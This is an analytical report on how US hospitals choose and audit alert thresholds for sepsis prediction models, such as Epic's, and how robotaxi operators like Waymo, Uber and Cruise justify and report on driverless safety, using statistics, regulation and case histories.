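American hospitals use software to predict which patients will deteriorate, fall, miss an appointment or return soon after going home. A prediction model usually turns the patient's record into a risk score, and the hospital decides how high the score must be before anyone acts on it. Hospitals generally do not have to publish audits of these models, whereas employers in New York City must publish audits of their hiring tools. But hospitals record what later happened to each patient, so they can test a limit against outcomes more easily than an employer can.

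### Which models the FDA regulates

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices in the United States, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must offer recommendations without directing the clinician, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently. The act also excludes software for hospital administration.

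In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions. Its 2022 guidance had treated any risk score for a specific disease as a device. The new version drops this statement, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a score that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A score for heart problems in the next 24 hours stays under FDA oversight because a clinician would have too little time to check it. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA did not say how far ahead a score must predict to avoid oversight, and that it made these changes without asking for public comment.

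The FDA still treats sepsis alarms as medical devices under its new policy. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician among its examples of devices, and officials repeated this in a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). But the guidance is not binding, and it sets no minimum accuracy for such an alarm. The FDA's first final guidance also came late, in September 2022, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the best-known sepsis model.

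Other agencies do not set a minimum either. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one federal office deals with the transparency of prediction tools in health records, another influences hospitals through payment policy, and none is responsible for a tool throughout its life. The hospital therefore has to decide how many missed cases and false alarms it will accept.

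### The 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software that about half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside this software and recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an independent test in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and counted an alert whenever the score reached 6.

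| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, was 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

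Many of the correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one in every 38 patients it flagged.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It would reduce them, but it could not have caught any of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed at a threshold of 6. A developer's test can also be correct without measuring what the hospital needs to know if the two define the condition differently, as Epic and the researchers did with sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but objects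 that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes.

The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that in a later study, the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

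### Was 6 a good place to set the alert?

The answer depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Statisticians combine the two in a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p* is the risk at which clinicians think acting on an alert is only just worthwhile. Suppose they would examine a patient with a 10% chance of sepsis but nobody with a lower chance. Among ten patients at that risk, they expect to examine nine needlessly to help one, and they consider this a fair exchange. Each false alarm therefore counts one-ninth (0.1/0.9) as much as a case caught.

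A hospital should compare the model with two simple alternatives that need no software. Alerting on nobody has a net benefit of zero. Alerting on everybody catches every case but makes every patient without sepsis a false alarm. With the Michigan figures, the net benefit per 1,000 hospital stays is:

| *p* | Alert at a score of 6 | Alert on everybody | Alert on nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 17.2 | 0 |
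| 10% | 4.2 | −37.4 | 0 |
| 15% | −6.2 | −98.4 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, for example, the model caught 21.9 cases and raised 159.4 false alarms per 1,000 stays. Counting nine false alarms as offsetting one caught case gives 21.9 − 159.4/9 = 4.2, which is equivalent to catching about four cases per 1,000 stays with no false alarms.

The model is the best of the three options only in the middle row. Patients with an alert at 6 had a 12.1% risk of sepsis and patients without one had a 5.4% risk, so the alert helped only clinicians whose *p* lay between those two figures. Clinicians with a higher *p* would do better to ignore the alerts, and those with a lower *p* would do better to examine everybody.

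A sensible *p* depends on what happens after an alert. If a nurse only has to look at the patient for two minutes, 2% may be high enough. If the hospital starts strong antibiotics straight away, *p* should be higher, because the drugs have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria.

Net benefit does not account for whether the hospital has enough nurses to examine every flagged patient. It counts every false alarm equally, although the twentieth in a shift probably does more harm than the first because staff stop paying attention. It also counts correct alerts as successes even when doctors had already recognised the case. If only the 183 patients without timely antibiotics count as successes, the alert has a higher net benefit than no alert only for clinicians who would act at a risk of 2.6% or less.

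The published summary of the Michigan study covers only one alert score, so an invented hospital can show how to choose between several. It has 10,000 admissions a year, of which 400 involve sepsis, and has tested three possible scores on its own records:

| Alert score | Cases caught | False alarms | Net benefit at *p* = 2% | at *p* = 5% | at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 | 3,000 | **259** | 162 | −13 |
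| 20 | 240 | 1,300 | 213 | **172** | 96 |
| 30 | 160 | 500 | 150 | 134 | **104** |

Net benefit is calculated over the whole year's admissions, and alerting on every patient never gives the highest value. The best alert score is different for each value of *p*. The hospital therefore sets its risk tolerance by choosing *p*, and it can work out the alert score once it has agreed on *p*. A hospital that starts with the score, perhaps by accepting the vendor's suggestion, has chosen a value of *p* without discussing it.

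The same calculation gives a safety threshold for the model itself. Its alerts are better than no alerts only while the share that are correct is above *p*. A hospital that has set *p* at 10% could check a sample of alerts every month and withdraw the model if clearly fewer than 10% are correct.

Without a written *p*, a hospital can easily loosen its limit without noticing. Nurses complain about false alarms, the hospital raises the alert score from 20 to 30, and the complaints stop. The change looks like an improvement because the share of correct alerts also goes up. But the model now misses 80 more patients a year, and staff may never connect those cases with the alert that didn't sound. Raising the score was the right decision if *p* is 10%, but if it is 5%, the hospital has given up some safety to reduce false alarms.

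### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trains it on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Both changes address criticisms of the first version.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four large American health systems. They looked for the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each system. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the values of *p* for which alerting at that score is better than both alerting on nobody and alerting on everybody.

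| Health system | Score that catches 60% | AUC | Alerts that were right | Useful range of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 2% to 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 3% to 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.5% to 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 1% to 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems, where the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the same patients. It also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, the new version's AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03.

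The differences in the first column are the best argument for local evaluation. If Michigan had used Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. If Emory had used Michigan's score of 14, it would have had many more false alarms. The scores differed this much even though all four systems had already adjusted the model to their own patients. A regulator therefore could not sensibly set one national alert score, which supports NIST's argument that limits depend on context. But it could set a minimum for the share of cases caught or the share of alerts that are correct, since those measures mean much the same everywhere.

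MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis was rarer among its patients. A hospital that compared products by AUC alone would miss this.

The 60% figure also somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there. At the other three systems, the corrected figure is between 48% and 54%.

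Once a model is in use, it also becomes harder to test. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so an alert can appear correct because it prompted a doctor to order them. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions, which is reassuring, but the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts. Running both versions silently would have allowed a better comparison, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off. A hospital adopting its first model can still test it silently, and should do so before launch. The study was also not designed to show whether the new version saves lives.

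This history partly supports the view that organisations learn, because the developer released a better product within about eighteen months of outside researchers publishing poor results. But Epic told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Some of those still using the old version may have found that it worked well enough for their patients, but outsiders cannot tell which ones checked.

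### How many hospitals test their models

The best national evidence comes from an annual survey of hospitals' information technology by the American Hospital Association. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, helps to fund it and has published the results for 2023 and 2024. The share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% to 71%. Among those hospitals, the share testing their models also rose:

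| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested any model for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested any model for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |
| Monitored any model after launch | not asked | 79% |

The figures for "any model" barely changed, so most of the growth seems to have come from hospitals that already tested a few of their models and began testing the rest. They did this without a general rule requiring it, which is evidence against drift, at least in how much testing hospitals do.

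However, the figures are probably too high. Hospitals reported on themselves, usually through the chief information officer. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that hospitals that did not reply were more often small, rural and outside any larger hospital group. ONC gave more weight to replies from similar hospitals to correct for this. But if small hospitals that test their models are also more willing to answer the survey than those that don't, weighting will not remove the error.

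In 2024, 15% of survey respondents could not say whether their hospital tested its models for accuracy, and 21% could not say whether it tested them for bias. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, so the results of any such tests probably did not influence decisions in those hospitals.

Shared responsibility may be part of the problem. ONC found that 74% of hospitals made more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a special committee and department heads. Several reviewers may notice more problems than a single reviewer would, but the hospital still needs a named person who can turn a model off.

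Like the surveys of companies, this survey counts tests rather than limits, and its published results do not show how many hospitals set a minimum in advance or withdrew a model that failed. The answers are also more than two years old, because the survey closed in September 2024.

### Careful hospitals and generative AI

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey and found that 31.5% of hospitals were using generative AI within their health records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to start within a year. Typical uses probably include drafting messages to patients and writing notes from recorded consultations.

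They then grouped the hospitals that used predictive models by how many of three checks each hospital applied to most or all of its models: testing for accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring after launch.

| Checks applied to predictive models | Share of these hospitals | Already using generative AI | Planning to within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% |
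| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% |

Everson and colleagues conclude that hospitals with robust evaluation were more likely to plan to use generative AI within a year than to be using it already. Both shares are 40.2% in the table, so the difference appears only when these hospitals are compared with others. Among hospitals that were using generative AI or planning to within a year, those that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to have started than those that did one, after adjustment for size, ownership, software supplier and other characteristics.

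One explanation is that hospitals used to testing want more evidence before they adopt something new. If so, careful hospitals adopt the technology perhaps a year later, and patients in less careful hospitals are the first to try it. The survey cannot prove this, because it covers a single point in time. Hospitals that did no checks were also slow to adopt generative AI, probably because they lacked the staff or the money.

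Whether a hospital adopted generative AI seems to have depended more on its software supplier than on its ability to test. Among hospitals using Epic's records software, 49% already had generative AI, compared with 16% of those using Oracle's. A hospital can easily start using a new feature in software it already owns, but testing that feature takes as much work as before.

### The gap between rich and poor hospitals

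Better-off hospitals are more likely to use AI and to test it. ONC found that 86% of hospitals in larger groups used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent ones. Local testing was also more common in hospitals that were large, urban or part of a group. For generative AI, Everson and colleagues found that 74% of the hospitals with the highest operating margins were using it or planned to within a year, compared with 52% of the rest. Hospitals with the most patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were somewhat less likely to be using it or planning to than otherwise similar hospitals.

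Patients in a hospital without a sepsis model are safe from its errors but get none of its benefits. Patients are most at risk in hospitals that can afford the software but not the people to test it. An earlier analysis by Nong and colleagues, cited by Everson and colleagues, found that slightly fewer than half of hospitals using predictive AI in 2023 consistently evaluated it on their own data, and that independent hospitals did so less often.

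Besides their financial problem, small hospitals have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose a rural hospital admits 2,000 patients a year, of whom 60 have sepsis, and its model catches 36 of them. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 71%. Even with a full year of data, the hospital could not tell whether the model was mediocre or fairly good. It also could not safely rely on a large hospital's result, because the scores differed so much between Michigan and Emory. Several similar small hospitals could pool their data, but pooling can hide a problem at one of them, as it did with hiring tools.

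*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviews published advice on governing AI in healthcare and finds that much of it assumes the resources of a large academic hospital. The paper proposes five levels of practice, so that each hospital can choose a realistic target. Such a target is more useful to a small hospital than a list of tasks it cannot carry out. However, a missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous in a small hospital, so hospitals that do less testing should use fewer or simpler models.

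### The Joint Commission's voluntary guidance

The Joint Commission is a private non-profit that inspects and accredits American hospitals. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. CHAI has nearly 3,000 member organisations, including hospitals, patient groups and technology companies, so the companies that sell the models help to shape the advice on how hospitals should check them.

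The partners published their first guidance in September 2025. It covers AI policies, privacy, data security, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and local validation and monitoring. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) describes it as non-binding. According to HIT Consultant (2025), organisations can interpret the recommendations on validation and monitoring flexibly and fit them into existing processes. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said the aim was to make the guidance usable for health systems of every size. This flexibility helps a small hospital to begin, but it also allows a hospital to count a brief look at the vendor's figures as validation.

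In June 2026, CHAI published more detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a certificate in the responsible use of AI. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports that certification is voluntary. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman explains that the certification assesses whether an organisation has sound governance, and does not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. As with ISO/IEC 42001, two hospitals with very different limits could presumably both qualify.

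It is unclear how many hospitals have obtained the certificate. The figures the partners publicise describe only how many organisations they could reach. The Joint Commission planned to offer certification to the more than 22,000 organisations it already accredits or certifies, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*. The Joint Commission (2025) also spoke of bringing good practice to over 80% of American healthcare organisations.

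The Joint Commission may still have more influence than most organisations that publish voluntary guidance. Its inspectors already visit hospitals, and its ordinary accreditation is one way to qualify for payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. If it moved some of the AI requirements into that accreditation, hospitals would find them hard to ignore. It could do this without choosing an alert score for any hospital. For each model that triggers urgent care, inspectors could ask for the value of *p* the hospital chose, who agreed to it, and the latest local figures for missed cases and correct alerts.

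## Robotaxis: company safety cases and the comparison with human drivers

The operator of a robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel, most needs to know how often its cars will kill someone. Road deaths are so rare per mile that the operator has to launch long before it can find out. A hospital, by contrast, can check a sepsis model against thousands of its own patients within a year.

### What the law required in late 2026

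In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for parts such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. None of these standards covers how well software drives. NHTSA can order recalls of defective vehicles, and since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report crashes of their automated cars.

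During 2026 the government mostly relaxed its rules on vehicle design. In June the Department of Transportation proposed letting purpose-built driverless cars omit the brake pedal (Popa, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). In July Amazon's Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car (Reason, *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race*, 2026). That month officials were also working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). NHTSA plans to start by asking the public how to test driving ability, so a binding standard is probably years away.

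California requires operators to hold permits and report crashes. Arizona and Texas mainly ask a company to declare that its cars meet certain conditions, such as being able to obey traffic law. None of the three sets a maximum crash rate. UN and European rules go a little further by using human driving as the baseline, although *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds their criteria for acceptable risk weakly defined.

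### Safety cases and UL 4600

An operator usually justifies removing the driver with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator might claim that the car will not hit people crossing the road at night, and support this with narrower claims that the sensors detect a person in the dark, the software predicts where that person will walk, and the brakes respond in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results. A reviewer then looks for ways a claim could be false despite the evidence, for example because every test used a marked crossing.

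UL 4600, a voluntary standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. It lists hazards the company has to address and calls for an assessor who is independent of the people who wrote the case, though the assessor may work for the same company. It also calls for measurements after launch to check whether the claims still hold. But it sets no maximum crash rate and no pass mark for road tests, so the company has to set its own limits, as it would under ISO/IEC 42001.

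The top claim in most safety cases is "absence of unreasonable risk", the car industry's definition of safety. Under the industry standard ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. Like NIST's "reasonable" risk tolerance, this definition contains no number. Another standard, ISO 21448, lets companies choose among several benchmarks, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). These benchmarks include the ALARP test and "positive risk balance", which requires the car to reduce risk overall. Requiring the car to be safer than a human driver is one version of positive risk balance.

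*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates limits on a fleet's overall record from limits for particular scenarios, because a good average can hide failures in one situation.

### How Waymo decides

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It has also published the most about how it decides to launch. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that the company applies to each new release. Some concern the rigour of its own processes, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses. Others concern how the car drives:

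| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Crashes and their severity in tests where another road user creates the danger | A reference driver, such as a model of someone sober who is watching the road |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity | Human crash rates, adjusted for conditions |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Target rates |
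| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Minimum scores and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the context |

At Waymo, the specialists responsible for each method recommend targets, a committee of senior managers reviews them, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation cycle, which stops managers from choosing them after seeing the results. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a gradual rollout or a cap on the fleet's mileage in each city.

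The paper leaves out the targets, so outsiders cannot check them and would not know if the board loosened one. It gives one cut-off, for deciding which severe scenarios get priority, as "X%". Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum values. That may be a good reason not to propose an industry-wide minimum, but it does not explain why Waymo could not publish its own targets.

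No criterion has automatic priority over the others. The board makes an overall judgement, so it can act on a problem that no formula would have covered. Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked deployments. But the board could let good results on eleven criteria outweigh a poor one on the twelfth. Everyone in this process works for Waymo, including the additional reviewer who checks the safety case for bias.

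### How many miles would prove it

Suppose a car's true death rate is *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *m* miles without a death is about e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. After *m* miles without a death, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

3/*m*.

The appliance retailer used the same rule for its 300 test conversations. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied it to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which gives 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. The paper also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its death rate precisely. The two middle rows of the table below extend that calculation.

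| What the operator wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths along the way | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the human one | 0 | 275 million |
| A death rate at least 20% lower than the human one | 0 | 344 million |
| A death rate no higher than the human one | 1 | 435 million |
| Its own death rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | about 96 | 8.8 billion |

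A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance in the first row and about 400 years to cover the distance in the last. Strictly speaking, the mileage count should also restart whenever the software changes. Waymo combines the miles driven on all its software releases, which is reasonable only if new versions are no worse than old ones.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so an operator can estimate their rate sooner. In the areas where Waymo drives, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone. Showing that a robotaxi matches that rate takes 3/0.21, or about 14 million miles without such a crash.

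### What an operator has to decide before the evidence is in

A hypothetical operator that has completed 2 million test miles without a serious injury could still have a true rate of serious-injury crashes as high as 1.5 per million miles, seven times the human rate. Over the next 10 million miles, with passengers, it could cause 15 such crashes where human drivers would have had two. It will probably do much better, but it has not yet driven enough miles to show that.

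A mileage cap limits the damage if the operator is wrong. If the operator has driven *m* miles so far and the highest serious-crash rate the evidence allows is 3/*m*, each new batch can be at most *m*/3 miles. This keeps the expected number of serious crashes in that batch to no more than one, since (3/*m*) × (*m*/3) = 1. The first batch would be about 670,000 miles. If no serious crashes occurred, the operator's total would pass 14 million miles during the seventh batch.

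The operator also has to decide in advance what it will do after the first serious crash. Over the 12 million miles of this rollout, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 92% chance of at least one serious crash, and a fleet twice as safe would still have a 72% chance. If the operator promised to shut down permanently after any serious crash, it would therefore probably have to end a good programme. But if it does not decide in advance, its managers will decide when they have the most to lose by stopping. It could instead write a rule based on causes, such as suspending the service whenever a car fails to brake for a person its sensors had detected.

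One argument for launching early is that waiting also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This result depends on the first cars being slightly safer, which an operator cannot prove in advance. An earlier RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), warned that public anger after a crash could stop the whole industry.

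### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers the first 56.7 million. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. Waymo employees did much of this research, but the company publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat it.

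A newer study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It uses the companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and includes only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's data page |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | about 50 million | 271.3 million |
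| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most |
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer | not among the headline results |
| Injury crashes | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | not calculated separately | 95% fewer (about 3 instead of 58) |

Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash reductions of 55% and 64%, so Waymo seems to have remained as safe while expanding. This is evidence against drift in its results, but it doesn't show whether its targets have changed.

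There have still been too few deaths to judge whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, as Waymo says. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in these areas, or roughly six over Waymo's total distance. Reyes Law, a law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, Shaban reported. In Dallas in August 2026, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a Waymo's path, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. Without the Dallas crash, the count at the end of June was two. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record is encouraging but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical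 significance.

### Which human drivers?

The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that this makes the average far too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo tests its software against a model of an attentive, sober driver, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rate, though they can allow for the age of the car. A study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

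The choice of area matters more. These are the two sets of figures for injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco:

| | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's data page | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% fewer |

The two studies' crash rates for human drivers differ by a factor of five. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. The studies also cover different years. Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers in both, but the size of their lead depends on these choices. A company whose cars did slightly worse than human drivers could use the same kinds of choices to show them doing better.

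Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers, because nobody inside them can get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no occupants. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes from several companies with human ones and found that occupancy accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. Putting fewer people at risk benefits the public, but that part of the difference doesn't reflect better driving.

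Researchers also rely on the companies' own accounts of crashes. Jang used a language model to classify these accounts and checked them against other fields in the same reports. In 18% of the crashes in which an airbag went off, the account did not mention the airbag and so had too little detail for the crash to count as reportable. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the accounts contained redactions.

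Despite a good average safety record, Waymo's cars in Austin kept illegally passing stopped school buses after several attempts to fix the problem, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and another in January 2026 after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo has a criterion for obeying traffic law, so either its tests missed the problem or its target allowed for it. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the target.

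### Uber in 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software did detect the danger, it waited one second before responding, a delay that Uber had added to stop the car from braking at false alarms. The employee had been looking at a phone.

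The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and said Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed. The test division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the employees, but managers rarely looked at the footage. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of the tests.

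The one-second delay involves the same trade-off as a hospital's alert score. It could be defensible if a second person was watching the road, but Uber combined it with less supervision, and apparently nobody was responsible for considering the two changes together. This is an example of drift through weaker checking. Uber learned from this only after a death, and put two employees back in each car when it resumed testing that December.

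### Cruise in 2023

In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian there, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had intended the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million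 over the incomplete reports, and separately accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Shortly before the crash, Cruise had publicised research in which its cars had fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. Even if that finding was right, it did not show what a car would do with a person trapped underneath. A scenario limit could have covered this case, for example by requiring the car to stay still after hitting someone until a human had checked.

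Cruise was penalised for failing to report the crash truthfully, not for breaching a safety limit, and California could suspend it because the state requires a permit. Uber tested in a state that required very little, and its main failing was a lack of internal controls. At Cruise, the car failed and the company also misreported the crash. Misreporting matters more when regulators have no limit of their own and depend on what the company tells them.

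### Have voluntary safety reports become more informative?

Since 2017 NHTSA has invited companies to publish assessments of their own safety. By late 2019 only 16 had done so, and the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the reports and evaluate them. Uber published its first assessment in November 2018, eight months after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg.

Waymo's reports have improved. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described the company's methods, and the 2025 paper added what each criterion compares and who approves the result. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes that researchers can match to the federal reports. In June 2025 it refocused its public data page on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). It compares best with human drivers on these outcomes, but they also matter most, and readers can still download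 the figures for minor crashes.

Other operators publish little or nothing about how far they drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report many minor collisions, which makes comparison with human drivers easier but removes some early signs of safety problems.

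As with New York's hiring audits, companies with poor results have a reason not to publish them, so voluntary reports tend to make the industry look safer than it is. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every operator to report its miles by month and location. Anyone could then calculate each company's crash rate, even if the government never decided how safe a robotaxi has to be.

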